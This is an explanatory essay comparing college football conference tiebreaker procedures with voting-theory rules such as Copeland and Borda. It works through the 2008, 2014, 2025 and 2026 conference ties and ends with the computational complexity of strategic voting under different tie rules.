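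### The SEC's six steps

The SEC's *Southeastern Conference Official Football Tiebreakers* (2024) lists six steps. CBS Sports' *2025 SEC Championship Game scenarios* (2025) lists the same six for the following season, and PFSN's *SEC Tiebreakers* restates them for a nine-game schedule. PFSN paraphrases the rules, so its version may not show smaller changes for 2026, but nothing suggests that the order of the steps changed.

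| Step | What the SEC compares | Closest counterpart in voting theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | Games among the tied teams | Copeland score within the tied group |
| B | Record against common opponents | Copeland score on the part of the table the tied teams share |
| C | Record against the best-placed common opponent, then the next | Second-order Copeland, in a stricter form |
| D | League winning percentage of all opponents | Sum of opponents' scores |
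| E | Capped scoring margin | Total margin, or the Borda count |
| F | Random draw | Drawing lots |

When three or more teams are tied, step A depends on whether they have all played one another. If they have, the team with the best record in those games goes to the championship game. Three teams can all have the same record in those games, but four can't.

If some of the tied teams haven't played each other, a team advances at this step only if it has beaten all the others, and is eliminated only if it has lost to all the others. In voting theory, these teams would be called the Condorcet winner and Condorcet loser of the tied group. With any other set of results, all the tied teams go to step B. Suppose A, B, C and D are tied, and A has beaten B and C but hasn't played D. A's two wins then give it no advantage at this step. Comparing A's 2–0 record with, say, D's 0–0 would be no easier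 to defend.

Step B uses only opponents that every tied team has played, and the number of these falls quickly as more teams tie. With a random nine-game schedule, two SEC teams would share 4.8 opponents on average, three would share 2.4 and four would share 1.1. One game can therefore decide a four-way tie. In one of the SEC's own examples, four tied teams have a single common opponent, and the only team that lost to it is eliminated. The lacrosse system Powerwise has an optional rule that ignores common-opponent records based on one game, but the SEC has no such rule.

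If the tied teams all have the same record against their common opponents, step C compares their results against those opponents one at a time, from the top of the conference standings down. In another of the SEC's examples, teams B and C are tied at 6–2 behind A at 7–1. Only B played A, so the step skips A. D and E are next at 5–3, and B and C both played each of them. D ranks higher because it beat E. B beat D and C lost to D, so B advances. If D and E hadn't played each other, the SEC would have combined the results against the two.

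Like second-order Copeland, this step counts the better win and overlooks the worse loss that must come with it.

Step D compares the combined league winning percentage of each tied team's opponents. Like any sum of opponents' scores, it could never break a tie in a complete round robin, so it works in the SEC only because schedules differ. Shared opponents add the same amount to both teams' totals, so if two tied teams each play nine games and share five opponents, only the records of the other four on each side can separate them. The calculation does not consider whether the tied teams beat those four. Because the league sets the schedule, this step comes close to rewarding teams for lucky schedules, though one can fairly argue that equal records mean more against better opponents.

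### The scoring margin, worked through

Step E uses a formula from SportSource Analytics, a data company. It compares each score with what the opponent usually scores and allows. Suppose a team scores s points and allows a, against an opponent that averages P points scored and Q points allowed. The team's figure for that game is

min(100 × s/Q, 200) − 100 × a/P.

In the SEC's example, Team A beats Team B 31–28. Team B averaged 24 points scored and 21 allowed over the season. Team A scored 31/21, or 147.6%, of what B usually allowed, and allowed 28/24, or 116.7%, of what B usually scored. The difference is about +31 percentage points. The SEC averages this difference over all of a team's league games, and the team with the highest average wins the tie.

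Other scores against the same opponent show how the formula behaves:

| Team A's result against B | Share of B's usual points allowed | Share of B's usual points scored | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won 63–0 | 200% (300% without the cap) | 0% | +200 |
| Won 42–0 | 200% | 0% | +200 |
| Won 31–28 | 148% | 117% | +31 |
| Won 17–14 | 81% | 58% | +23 |
| Lost 28–31 | 133% | 129% | +4 |

Because of the cap, a team gains nothing by scoring more than 42 points against this opponent, but it still benefits from running up the score below that. A three-point win is worth more in a high-scoring game than in a low-scoring one, and a narrow loss can earn a positive figure. The cap applies only to points scored. If Team A allowed 72 points to B, the second percentage would be 300%, so one terrible defeat can lower a team's figure by more than the best possible win can raise it.

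If the margin fails too, the commissioner draws names while the schools' athletic directors watch on a videoconference.

### Starting again

Once a step has picked one team, the SEC sends the teams still in contention back to step A. This restart rule can change which teams advance.

In an SEC example, three 6–2 teams have two common opponents. A went 2–0 against those opponents, B went 1–1 and C went 0–2. A takes a place in the championship game, and B and C return to the head-to-head step as a two-team tie. Suppose C had beaten B, and A had played neither. C's win didn't count in the three-team tie because no team had beaten both of the others. It does count in the two-team tie, so C takes the other place. If the league had filled both places by record against common opponents, B would have gone instead of C.

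The argument for restarting is that a game between two teams is better evidence about those two than anything else in the table, so the league should use it as soon as it can. The drawback is that a team's fate depends on the order in which others leave the group. Two of the SEC's examples of four-way ties for first show this. In the example with one common opponent, Team D is 0–1 and the other three are 1–0, so D is out. In the example with two common opponents, A is 2–0, B and C are 1–1 and D is 0–2. A takes one place, and D competes with B and C for the other. D has a worse record than in the first example but can still qualify, because one team leads the group instead of three.

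The rules are harsher for a tie for second place because only one place is left. If a step produces a single leader, that team goes through and the other tied teams are eliminated.

### The Big Ten's version

The Big Ten (2024) uses nearly the same list, but with a SportSource rating instead of the SEC's scoring margin at step five. The two conferences differ more in how the steps connect. When some of the tied teams haven't met, a team that has beaten all the others advances, but a team that has lost to all of them is not eliminated. This is why head-to-head results would break only about 20% of three-way ties.

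The Big Ten also restarts less often than the SEC, going back to the beginning only after a step has produced a clear leader. If a step removes a team but leaves three or more tied, those teams move on to the next step, whereas the SEC would send them back to head-to-head. Suppose A has beaten B and C but hasn't played D, and D drops out at the common-opponents step. In the SEC, A would then advance for having beaten both remaining teams. In the Big Ten, A, B and C are next compared on their records against the best-placed common opponent, and A's wins over B and C still don't count.

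| Step | SEC | Big Ten | ACC from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head-to-head | Head-to-head | Head-to-head |
| 2 | Common opponents | Common opponents | SportSource ranking |
| 3 | Best-placed common opponent | Best-placed common opponent | Draw |
| 4 | Opponents' winning percentage | Opponents' winning percentage | |
| 5 | Capped scoring margin | SportSource rating | |
| 6 | Draw | Draw | |

With one week of the 2026 season left, six Big Ten teams could still reach the title game. *Big Ten outlines tiebreakers, clinch scenarios for football conference championship game* (Bozich, 2026) reprints the conference's list of every combination of results that would put each of them there. One of UCLA's paths needed UCLA and Oregon to lose, seven other named teams to win, and UCLA to have a higher SportSource ranking than Iowa. The fifth step, the SportSource ranking, is therefore unlikely to be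 needed but could be, and a fan could not have worked out from the results whether UCLA would rank above Iowa.

### The ACC's shortcut

The ACC rewrote its tiebreaker rules in July 2026 after a five-way tie for second place the year before. No team in the tie had beaten all the others, and the conference worked down its list of tiebreakers to opponents' winning percentage, which sent Duke, 7–5 overall, to the title game while Miami, at 10–2, missed out. CBS Sports' *ACC unveils new tiebreaker rules after last year's 5-way tie* says that the old measure drew attention away from the quality of the teams in the race.

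The ACC's new procedure no longer considers common opponents or opponents' records. Kelley's *ACC announces new football tiebreaking procedures* lists the steps. The ACC breaks a tie between two teams by their head-to-head result, then by SportSource's Team Success Ranking, then by a draw. If three or more teams are tied and have all played one another, it uses their records against one another, then the ranking, then the draw. If some haven't played one another, a team that beat all the others advances and a team that lost to all of them is eliminated, as in the SEC, and the ranking comes next. After each decision, the ACC works out again which teams are tied and restarts the procedure.

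Some ACC teams play eight games and others nine. The ACC doesn't want the eight-game teams to gain or lose from playing one fewer, so it counts them as tied with any nine-game team that has the same number of wins or the same number of losses. A 7–1 team would have been 8–1 or 7–2 after a ninth game, and the rule counts it as tied with teams that have either record. This is sensible because it doesn't treat the unplayed game as a win or a loss.

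Counting teams as tied when they have equal wins or equal losses also creates a puzzle, which a reader of Kelley's article spotted. Suppose Miami is 8–1, Clemson 7–1 and Duke 7–2, and Duke beat Clemson. Clemson is tied with Miami on losses and with Duke on wins, but Miami and Duke aren't tied with each other. Kelley's summary resolves this by building the tied group around the team with the best winning percentage. That team is Miami, Clemson joins it, and the two take both places, so Duke's win over Clemson isn't considered. If Miami had gone 9–0, it would have taken the first place alone. Clemson would then have had the best record of the remaining teams, and Duke, tied with it on wins, would have taken the second place on head-to-head. FootballScoop expects a simpler complaint, from the coach of a 7–2 team that loses its place to a 6–2 team.

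The ACC's athletic directors approved the policy after reviewing more than 10,000 simulated seasons. The league's announcement does not give the results, including how often the ranking decided a place, or explain what counted as a fair outcome. The simulations may have been thorough, but people outside the league can learn little from them.

SportSource doesn't publish the formula for its ranking, but it supplies the same ranking to the national playoff committee, so a team that does well on it is likely to do well with the committee too. That seems to be why the ACC uses it. The league wants its strongest playoff candidates in its title game, and Fox Sports reported that commissioner Jim Phillips told reporters the game would have "the two most deserving teams". SportSource's ranking is also ready by Saturday night or Sunday morning, whereas the committee's own appears on Tuesday, too late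 for planning a game the following Saturday. Deen's *ACC hires contractor to break potential 3-way tie in Atlantic* describes a deal the league made with SportSource in 2016 for the same reason. The American Conference uses the committee's ranking directly after head-to-head, according to Front Office Sports.

A rating almost never produces another tie, and it can use games against teams outside the conference, which the SEC's first five steps leave out. But a conference title has traditionally gone to the team that did best in conference games, and now a nonconference win over Alabama in September would help a team in an ACC tie. A secret formula also makes the result impossible to check. College hockey moved from pairwise comparisons to a rating in 2025, but its committee published the weights.

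### How the national committee ranks level teams

Teams that don't win their conferences depend on the playoff selection committee for a place in the playoff. The committee faces much the same problem with more than 130 teams, most of which have never played each other, and it has no fixed order of steps for ranking them.

Under its published procedure, the committee votes in batches. The members agree on a pool of six teams, and each member ranks the six from first to last. The three teams with the lowest rank totals take the next three places in the list, and the other three go into the next pool with three new ones. This is a Borda count on six teams, so the result can go against a majority of members. Suppose seven of thirteen members rank team A third and team B fourth, while the other six rank B third and A sixth. A's ranks total 57 and B's total 46, so B finishes higher, although seven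 members preferred A.

When teams look comparable, members are supposed to consider head-to-head results in their discussion, along with conference titles, strength of schedule and results against common opponents. The procedure doesn't rank these criteria or define "comparable", which leaves members a good deal of discretion.

The 2025 choice between Miami and Notre Dame depended on that word. Miami had beaten Notre Dame in the first game of the season and both finished 10–2, but the committee ranked Notre Dame higher every week until the last. Going into the final weekend, Notre Dame was tenth, Brigham Young University (BYU) eleventh and Miami twelfth. BYU then lost its conference championship game and fell behind Miami, which left Miami and Notre Dame next to each other. The committee compared the two directly, cited their game, and put Miami ahead. FootballScoop wrote that the committee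 "conveniently remembered" the game. Miami got the last at-large place and Notre Dame was left out.

Neither Miami nor Notre Dame played that weekend. Their order changed because a third team, BYU, lost. Holliday's "immunity to spoilers" condition rules out this kind of dependence in elections. It makes sense for the committee to use the August game only when the two teams are otherwise close, since one game shouldn't outweigh a clearly better season. But that doesn't justify the change, because the two records were as close in late November as they were a week later, regardless of BYU's place in the list. The committee could have avoided the problem by comparing the two teams directly in November.

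The choice between Miami and Notre Dame also affected the ACC, which would have had no team in the playoff without Miami, as Bleacher Report pointed out. Duke won the ACC title game but didn't get into the playoff, and places reserved for champions went to Tulane and James Madison. Miami went on to the national final, where it lost 27–21 to Indiana (Reed, 2026, *ACC revamps tiebreakers for conference title game*). That run is some evidence that Miami belonged in the field, but it doesn't show how Notre Dame would have done.

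Head-to-head results still appear to carry weight. Sports Illustrated's *Every College Football Playoff Selection Committee Decision That Will Impact the Bracket* (2026), written just before the 2026 bracket came out, described Tennessee as unlikely to get the last first-round bye, partly because it had lost to Texas. Texas and Wake Forest had not played each other, so the article compared them on other measures. Texas had played the fourth-hardest schedule, against Wake Forest's sixtieth, and had beaten three ranked teams to Wake Forest's one. Wake Forest had a conference title and better recent form.

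The committee also adopted measures in 2025 that put more emphasis on schedule strength. In 2026 it added a "strength of conference" measure, and CBS Sports' *Data shows the CFP committee is boosting the SEC more than ever* reports that the SEC lobbied for it and has benefited most. Step D in the SEC's own rules rewards a team for its opponents, and the new measure similarly rewards a team for its conference.

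### The 24-team playoff and the end of title games

Officials announced on 9 November 2026 that the playoff will grow from 12 teams to 24 in the 2027 season, and ESPN signed a five-year television deal worth nearly $1.7 billion, according to Field Level Media's *CFP, ESPN sign deal to expand to 24-team playoff with 2027 season*. Executive director Rich Clark said at the press conference that the management committee's vote was unanimous (transcript, College Football Playoff, 2026). Five places are automatic and the selection committee will fill the other 19. Sixteen of the 23 games will take place on campuses.

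41NBC's *SEC title game to end as College Football Playoff expands* (2026) reports that the same change ends the championship games of the four richest conferences, the SEC, Big Ten, ACC and Big 12. The December 2026 games were the last.

It is less clear how the four conferences will name their champions. In *The CFP is getting bigger*, published shortly before the announcement, Hodges (2026) wrote that four of the automatic places would go to these conferences' champions "as determined by each league". The fifth goes to the highest-ranked team from the other six conferences, so it depends on the committee, not a league table. Clark said the committee would keep its present process for now but would review it with 24 teams in mind, including how many teams to rank each week.

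When two teams tie for first in the SEC, both currently go to the championship game, and the tie-breaker decides only which of them is the home team. From 2027, if the conferences keep their current rules, the same steps would decide the title. About 40% of pairs of teams in the SEC and 47% in the Big Ten don't meet in a given season, so a two-team tie for first would often have to be broken by records against common opponents or by a later step. In a three-way tie, the records of teams that weren't in contention could decide the championship.

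The effect on the playoff itself should be smaller. With 19 at-large places, most teams that share first place in a major conference will get in regardless, so a team that lost a tie-breaker would miss the conference title and perhaps a better seed. Under the 12-team format, losing a tie-breaker could keep a team out of the playoff, as nearly happened to Miami.

Conferences could also let teams share the title, but they would still have to choose one for the automatic place. The Big Ten already has a rule for this, in case its championship game can't be played. The top two teams become co-champions, and the automatic place goes to the winner of their game if they have played. If they haven't, the conference compares their results against common opponents, then goes through the rest of its usual tiebreakers. Hodges points to a less happy precedent from 2014, when Baylor and TCU both finished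 8–1 in the Big 12. Baylor had beaten TCU 61–58, but the conference named them co-champions, and neither made that year's four-team playoff.

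## Four conference ties worked through

Conferences differ in how many tie-breakers they have to apply. The Big 12 needed its fifth tie-breaker in 2008, and in 2014 it had none for choosing a single champion. The ACC needed its fourth in 2025, and the Big Ten its third in 2026.

### Oklahoma, Texas and Texas Tech, 2008

The Big 12 had two divisions of six teams in 2008, and the division winners met for the title. Each team played the other five in its division and three teams from the other one. In the North, Missouri and Nebraska tied at 5–3, and Missouri went through because it had beaten Nebraska 52–17. In the South, three teams finished 7–1 and had beaten one another in a cycle:

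| | v. Oklahoma | v. Texas | v. Texas Tech | Other league games | League record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | – | Lost 35–45 | Won 65–21 | 6–0 | 7–1 |
| Texas | Won 45–35 | – | Lost 33–39 | 6–0 | 7–1 |
| Texas Tech | Lost 21–65 | Won 39–33 | – | 6–0 | 7–1 |

The league had seven steps for a tie among three or more teams. It needed five of them:

| Step | Oklahoma | Texas | Texas Tech |
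|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Games among the tied teams | 1–1 | 1–1 | 1–1 |
| 2. Games within the division | 4–1 | 4–1 | 4–1 |
| 3. Games against the other South teams, from the top down | 3–0 | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| 4. Games against common league opponents | 4–0 | 4–0 | 4–0 |
| 5. National ranking | 0.9351 (2nd) | 0.9223 (3rd) | 0.7805 (7th) |

After the first step failed, the next three were bound to fail too. Each team's only league loss was to one of the other two, so all three had perfect records against everyone else. Comparing opponents' winning percentages, now the SEC's fourth step, wouldn't have broken the tie either. From the North, Oklahoma and Texas Tech had both played Nebraska (5–3), Kansas (4–4) and Kansas State (2–6), while Texas had played Missouri (5–3), Kansas (4–4) and Colorado (2–6). Each set of opponents had 11 wins in total, and the three teams' opponents in the South also had equal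 combined records.

That left the Bowl Championship Series ranking, which combined polls of coaches and journalists with computer ratings such as Colley's. Oklahoma led Texas by 0.0128 on a scale that runs up to 1, so it went to the title game.

Texas fans argued that their team had beaten Oklahoma by ten points on neutral ground, while the home team had won the other two games. But Texas Tech had beaten Texas, and Oklahoma had beaten Texas Tech by 44. Two reasonable ways of using the scores give different answers. Texas had the smallest loss, at 6 points, compared with 10 for Oklahoma and 44 for Texas Tech. Oklahoma had the best total margin, at +34, compared with +4 for Texas and −38 for Texas Tech. Oklahoma's lead came from its 44-point win over Texas Tech. If the league had capped each winning margin at 14 points, Oklahoma and Texas would both have been on +4.

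A small change to the fifth step would also have reversed the result. That step sent the highest-ranked team straight through. If it had only removed the lowest-ranked team, Texas Tech, the league's two-team rule would have sent Texas, which had beaten Oklahoma. The Big 12 moved partway towards this in 2010. Under the revised rule, if the top two tied teams were next to each other in the national ranking, the winner of their game went through. Oklahoma and Texas were second and third, so Texas would have qualified.

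Texas led Texas Tech 33–32 in the last minute when a Texas defender dropped an interception. Texas Tech then scored with one second left. If the defender had caught the ball, Texas would have finished 8–0 and won the division outright instead of tying.

Oklahoma beat Missouri 62–21 for the conference title, then lost the national championship game 24–14 to Florida. Texas won the Fiesta Bowl and finished 12–1. The league gave all three tied teams a trophy as South champions, since the tie-breaker decided only who played for the conference title.

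### Baylor and TCU, 2014

By 2014 the Big 12 had ten teams, no divisions and no championship game. Every team played the other nine, so the conference schedule was a complete round robin of 45 games. Baylor and TCU both finished 8–1. Baylor beat TCU 61–58 but lost 41–27 at West Virginia, a team TCU beat 31–30. Both beat the other seven teams.

With no blanks in the table, every tie-breaker based on wins can be worked out by hand:

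| Tie-breaker | Baylor | TCU | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head record | 1–0 | 0–1 | Baylor |
| Record against common opponents | 7–1 | 8–0 | TCU |
| League wins of the teams beaten | 32 | 29 | Baylor |
| League wins of all opponents | 37 | 37 | Neither |
| Smallest loss | 14 points | 3 points | TCU |

Baylor's total for beaten opponents is higher because its extra win was over TCU, which had eight league wins, while TCU's was over West Virginia, which had five. Baylor also had the worse loss, since it lost to West Virginia and TCU lost to Baylor. The league could have defended either choice with a standard tie-breaker, although most leagues use head-to-head first.

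The Big 12 named both teams co-champions because it did not use tie-breakers to pick a single champion at the time. It adopted a head-to-head rule for two-team ties starting with the 2015 season. If that rule had applied a year earlier, Baylor would have been the only champion.

A different result in either of two close TCU games would also have prevented the tie. TCU led Baylor by 21 points in the fourth quarter and would have finished 9–0 if it had won. If TCU had lost to West Virginia, which it beat by one point, it would have finished 7–2 and Baylor would have won the title outright.

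The shared title mattered because the first national playoff had only four places. A week before the final ranking, the selection committee had TCU third, Ohio State fifth and Baylor sixth. All three then won, but the committee moved Ohio State up to fourth and Baylor up to fifth, and dropped TCU to sixth. The playoff field was Alabama, Oregon, Florida State and Ohio State, each the champion of its conference.

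The co-championship was probably not the reason both teams were left out. Baylor was only one place short, so a clear title might have been enough, but the committee had already ranked Baylor above TCU, as a head-to-head rule would have done, and still preferred Ohio State. Ohio State had just won its conference championship game 59–0. The Big 12 did not hold a championship game, and a tie-breaker would not have changed that.

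TCU beat Mississippi 42–3 in the Peach Bowl. Baylor lost the Cotton Bowl 42–41 to Michigan State after leading 41–21, and Ohio State won the national title.

### Duke and Miami, 2025

The ACC had 17 teams in 2025, and each played eight league games. Virginia finished first at 7–1, and five teams tied at 6–2 for the other place in the championship game.

| Team | Overall record | Beat, among the tied teams | Lost to, among the tied teams | Opponents' league wins, out of 64 games | Opponents' winning percentage |
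|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | 7–5 | None | Georgia Tech | 32 | 50.0% |
| Miami | 10–2 | Pittsburgh | SMU | 28 | 43.8% |
| Georgia Tech | 9–3 | Duke | Pittsburgh | 28 | 43.8% |
| Pittsburgh | 8–4 | Georgia Tech | Miami | 27 | 42.2% |
| SMU | 8–4 | Miami | None | 27 | 42.2% |

The five teams had played only four of the ten possible games among themselves. SMU beat Miami, Miami beat Pittsburgh, Pittsburgh beat Georgia Tech, and Georgia Tech beat Duke. There was no cycle, and a ranking based on those four games alone would have put SMU first and Duke last. But the head-to-head step could only separate a team that had beaten all four others or lost to all four, and no team had done either.

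The next two steps compared results against common opponents. Only Syracuse had played all five tied teams, and it had lost to all of them, so both steps left them tied. The fourth step compared the league records of each team's opponents, and Duke finished ahead by four wins.

Duke led in opponents' league wins because of the teams it lost to. It was the only one of the five that played Virginia, which beat it 34–17. Virginia had seven league wins and Georgia Tech, which also beat Duke, had six, so those two teams supplied 13 of the 32 wins by Duke's opponents. If Duke had lost to a team with three league wins instead of to Virginia, its total would have been 28, level with Miami and Georgia Tech, even though the loss would have been worse.

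Counting only the wins of the opponents that each team beat removes this effect. Duke and SMU, which hadn't played each other, would then have tied for first with 19 wins, ahead of Miami and Georgia Tech with 18 and Pittsburgh with 17. Miami's case rested mostly on its games outside the league, including its win over Notre Dame, which the first four steps didn't consider.

Reversing one game between other teams could close the gap between Duke and Miami by at most two wins, so bringing them level would have taken at least two reversals. A single different result on the last day could have kept Duke out of the championship game more directly. If SMU had beaten California, it would have tied Virginia at 7–1, and those two would have played for the title. Pittsburgh would also have finished 7–1 if it had beaten Miami.

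Under the procedure the ACC adopted in 2026, SportSource's ranking would have applied as soon as head-to-head results failed to break the tie. Miami would almost certainly have won the tiebreaker over Duke, which had lost all three of its nonconference games against top-division teams and hadn't been ranked all season. The new procedure was hardly needed in its first year. According to K105's *A 6-way race for the Big Ten title* (2026), Miami and Wake Forest had both secured their places with a week to go.

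Duke won its rematch with Virginia 27–20 in overtime. Fox Sports' *ACC Changes Conference Title Game Tiebreakers Following Miami-Duke Controversy* (2026) noted that this was Duke's first outright ACC title since 1962. Duke still missed the playoff, while Tulane, which had beaten Duke in September, got in.

### Indiana, Iowa and UCLA, 2026

UCLA was unbeaten until 21 November, when it lost at Michigan in three overtimes. Indiana, the defending national champion, lost the same weekend, as SI's *UCLA's Triple-Overtime Loss at Michigan Headlines an Awful Week* (2026) reported. A week later UCLA lost 45–10 to USC, while Iowa beat Nebraska 31–7 and Indiana beat Purdue 41–14. UCLA, Iowa and Indiana all finished 7–2 in the Big Ten, with two places available in the championship game.

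None of the three had played either of the others. In an 18-team league with nine games each, fewer than one group of three in ten would be in that position under a random schedule. The head-to-head step therefore had nothing to compare, and the Big Ten moved on to the three opponents that all of them had played. Lawson (2026), in *Iowa Football Left Out of Big Ten Title Game*, gives the results:

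| Common opponent | Indiana | UCLA | Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (4–5 in the league) | Won | Won 34–20 | Lost 10–13 |
| Michigan (3–6 in the league) | Won | Lost | Won |
| Purdue | Won | Won | Won |
| Record | 3–0 | 2–1 | 2–1 |

Indiana took the first place in the title game, and the tiebreaker started again with Iowa and UCLA. They hadn't played each other, and their records against the opponents they shared were identical. The third step compared their results against those opponents one at a time, in order of league finish. Minnesota had finished one game above Michigan, so the results against Minnesota were compared first. UCLA had beaten Minnesota and Iowa had lost to them, so UCLA went to the title game.

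Michigan and Minnesota both had losing records, but their order in the standings decided whether UCLA or Iowa played for the championship. If Michigan and Minnesota had swapped places, the comparison would have reached Michigan first. Iowa had beaten Michigan and UCLA had lost to it, so Iowa would have played instead of UCLA, even with all of Iowa's and UCLA's own results unchanged.

A swap would have needed more than one different result, though. The scenarios Bozich reprinted before the last weekend, together with the final standings, imply that Minnesota was then 4–4 and Michigan 3–5. Both lost their last games, Minnesota to Wisconsin and Michigan to Ohio State. If Michigan had won, both would have finished 4–5, and the Big Ten would have combined the results against them. Iowa and UCLA would each have been 1–1 against the pair and moved to the fourth step, their opponents' winning percentage.

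According to the conference's list, Iowa would have won that step if Northwestern, Penn State or Rutgers had also won that weekend. If all three had lost, SportSource's ranking would have decided it. For Michigan to finish above Minnesota, Minnesota would also have had to lose one of the four league games it won. One was its 13–10 win over Iowa, and if Iowa had won that game, it would have been 8–1 and needed no tie-breaker.

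Oregon's home game against Washington came closer to sending Iowa through. Hlas (2026) had worked out in *Tiebreaking bottleneck* that Iowa's most likely route was for five favorites, Iowa, Wisconsin, USC, Indiana and Oregon, to win. The first four won, but Oregon, a 14-point favorite, lost 33–27 in two overtimes.

An Oregon win would have made it a four-way tie at 7–2, and the conference's list shows that Oregon and Iowa would have qualified instead of Indiana and UCLA, the two teams that played for the title. Indiana's 3–0 record against Minnesota, Michigan and Purdue would no longer have been enough with Oregon in the group. Hlas explains that Iowa would have qualified on its opponents' combined league record, which is why its fans needed Wisconsin to beat Minnesota. Iowa had played both teams, so its opponents' combined record would have been the same whoever won, but a Minnesota win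 would have helped Indiana.

Indiana beat UCLA 31–21 in the championship game, as Bozich reported in *Instant Recap* (2026). Iowa, which did not play that weekend, had climbed to tenth in the committee's last ranking before the bracket, according to CBS News' *Iowa cracks top 10 and could reach the 12-team College Football Playoff*. KXnO's *CFP Playoff Field Revealed* (2026) lists Indiana and Iowa among the 12 playoff teams, but not UCLA. Losing the tie-breaker kept Iowa from playing for the conference title, but it also spared Iowa a thirteenth game that could have knocked it out of the playoff.

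## Manipulating the result through its ties

A Copeland winner can be found quickly from the ballots. Filling in the pairwise table takes one comparison per voter for each pair of candidates, so 1,000 voters and ten candidates need 45,000 comparisons. One pass over the table then gives every score. Second-order Copeland, which breaks ties by comparing the total scores of the opponents each tied candidate beat, needs one more pass.

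Finding a way to change the winner can be much harder, and the difficulty depends largely on how the rule treats ties. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that any rule for picking one winner from three or more possible winners sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting preferences, unless a single voter dictates the result. In 1989 Bartholdi and colleagues asked whether a rule could at least make such opportunities hard to find, and they measured the difficulty using the theory of NP-hardness. In this theory, a method is quick if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem belongs to NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and it is NP-hard if a quick method for it would give a quick method for everything in NP (a problem that is both is NP-complete). Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard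 problem.

### One dishonest ballot

In the four-candidate election above, two voters rank A-B-C-D, two rank B-C-D-A and one ranks D-A-B-C. The first four voters split 2–2 on A against each rival, so the last voter decides all three of A's contests. If that voter ranks the candidates honestly, A loses to D and ties with B for first. If the voter moves A above D, A beats everyone and wins outright. The switch does not hurt the chances of D, the voter's favorite, because B and C both beat D whatever this voter does.

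Bartholdi and colleagues describe a simple method for finding a ballot that makes a chosen candidate win. The voter ranks that candidate first, then fills each following place with anyone who can take it without stopping the chosen candidate from winning. If at any place nobody fits, no ballot will make the chosen candidate win.

Suppose someone pays the D-A-B-C voter to get C a share of first place. If the voter ranks C first, C beats A and D and has 2 points. The voter can't rank B second, because B would then beat all three rivals. The voter can rank A second, since A would beat B and D but lose to C. Ranking B third and D last gives the ballot C-A-B-D, which leaves A, B and C tied on 2 points.

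The voter never has to undo a placement. Under plain Copeland, the only part of a ballot that affects a candidate's score is the set of candidates ranked below it, and the score can't fall when that set grows. Suppose a successful ballot exists and the voter has filled the first few places. The unplaced candidate ranked highest on the successful ballot can safely go next. Every candidate now below it was also below it on the successful ballot, so it scores no more than it did there, while the voter's chosen candidate, ranked first, scores no less. With ten candidates, the voter needs at most 45 trial placements. The same method works for the Borda count, minimax, and a weighted mixture of these scores with Copeland's.

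### Why the second-order tie-breaker is different

A second-order total breaks that guarantee because it depends on contests between other candidates. Ranking one rival low may give a win to a candidate whom a second rival has beaten, and that win raises the second rival's total. Even ranking the favorite first can backfire, because the favorite's extra wins raise its Copeland score, which counts toward the total of every rival who beat it.

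Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful ballot is NP-complete when second-order Copeland breaks the ties. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as an election. The puzzle is to determine whether some choice of true and false meets every condition in a list, with conditions such as "x is true or y is false or z is true".

Each condition has one rival candidate, and every rival has the same number of wins as the favorite. Each variable has two minor candidates, one for "true" and one for "false", whose contest is tied until the manipulator votes. Each rival has beaten the three minor candidates that stand for the three ways of meeting its condition, and it trails the favorite by 3 points on the second-order total. When a minor candidate wins its tied contest, every rival that beat it gains a point, so a rival catches the favorite only if all three of the minor candidates it beat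 win their contests.

If a minor candidate's loss means that its statement is true, the favorite wins outright exactly when every condition has at least one true statement. Finding the right ballot therefore solves the puzzle, which has 2ⁿ possible answers for n variables.

*Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) describes second-order Copeland as the first rule with an easily computed winner that anyone had proved computationally hard to manipulate, and adds that America's National Football League has used it to break ties. Manipulation is hard only when the field is very large, though. For three variables and four conditions, the construction in the proof uses 132 candidates. With 30 variables it uses 1,302, and the manipulator has about a billion combinations to try, which an ordinary computer can do. In a small field the manipulator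 can test every possible ballot, as Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledge. Four candidates allow only 24 rankings, and seven allow 5,040.

### How the tie value changes the difficulty

Several other ways of changing the winner also become easier or harder as the tie value α varies. In the table, "easy" means that a problem has a quick method of solution.

| Task | α = 0 | α between 0 and 1 | α = 1 |
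|---|---|---|---|
| One voter misreports | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Two voters misreport together | NP-hard | NP-hard, with no proof for ½ as of 2021 | NP-hard |
| Voters with unequal weights get one of three candidates a share of first place | NP-hard | NP-hard | Easy |
| The same voters make that candidate the sole winner | NP-hard | Easy | Easy |
| A briber rewrites a limited number of ballots | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
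| An organiser adds any number of candidates to help a favorite | Easy | NP-hard | Easy |
| An organiser adds or removes candidates to stop someone winning | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| An organiser adds or removes a limited number of voters | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The second row begins with *Copeland Voting* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2008), which proved it for every α strictly between 0 and 1 except ½. Two ballots can cancel out in one contest and combine in another, so the two voters must plan their ballots together. If they both back the loser of a contest decided by two votes, it becomes a tie. The old winner loses 1 − α points and the old loser gains α, so the total falls when α is below ½ and rises when α is above ½. The proof treats these two ranges separately and does not cover ½, where the total stays the same.

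Later work extended the result to tie values of 0 and 1, but *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) still described it as proven for every value except ½, the value used in the usual form of Copeland's rule.

The effect of α is clearest when voters have different weights, as shareholders do. Suppose the candidates are P, A and B. One voter with 13 votes ranks them A-P-B, and another with 13 ranks them B-A-P. Five allies with 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 votes want P to win alone, and all rank P first. P then ties A 26–26 and beats B 39–13, while the contest between A and B depends on the allies.

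If a tie is worth half a point, the allies can all rank B above A, and P wins with 1½ points to B's 1 and A's ½. If a tie is worth nothing, the same ballots leave P and B level on 1 point. P can then win alone only if A and B also tie, so the allies must split their 26 votes into two equal halves, such as 5 + 8 and 3 + 4 + 6. Splitting a list of numbers evenly is an NP-complete problem, but it is hard only when the numbers are very large, so shareholders with ordinary holdings could still solve it.

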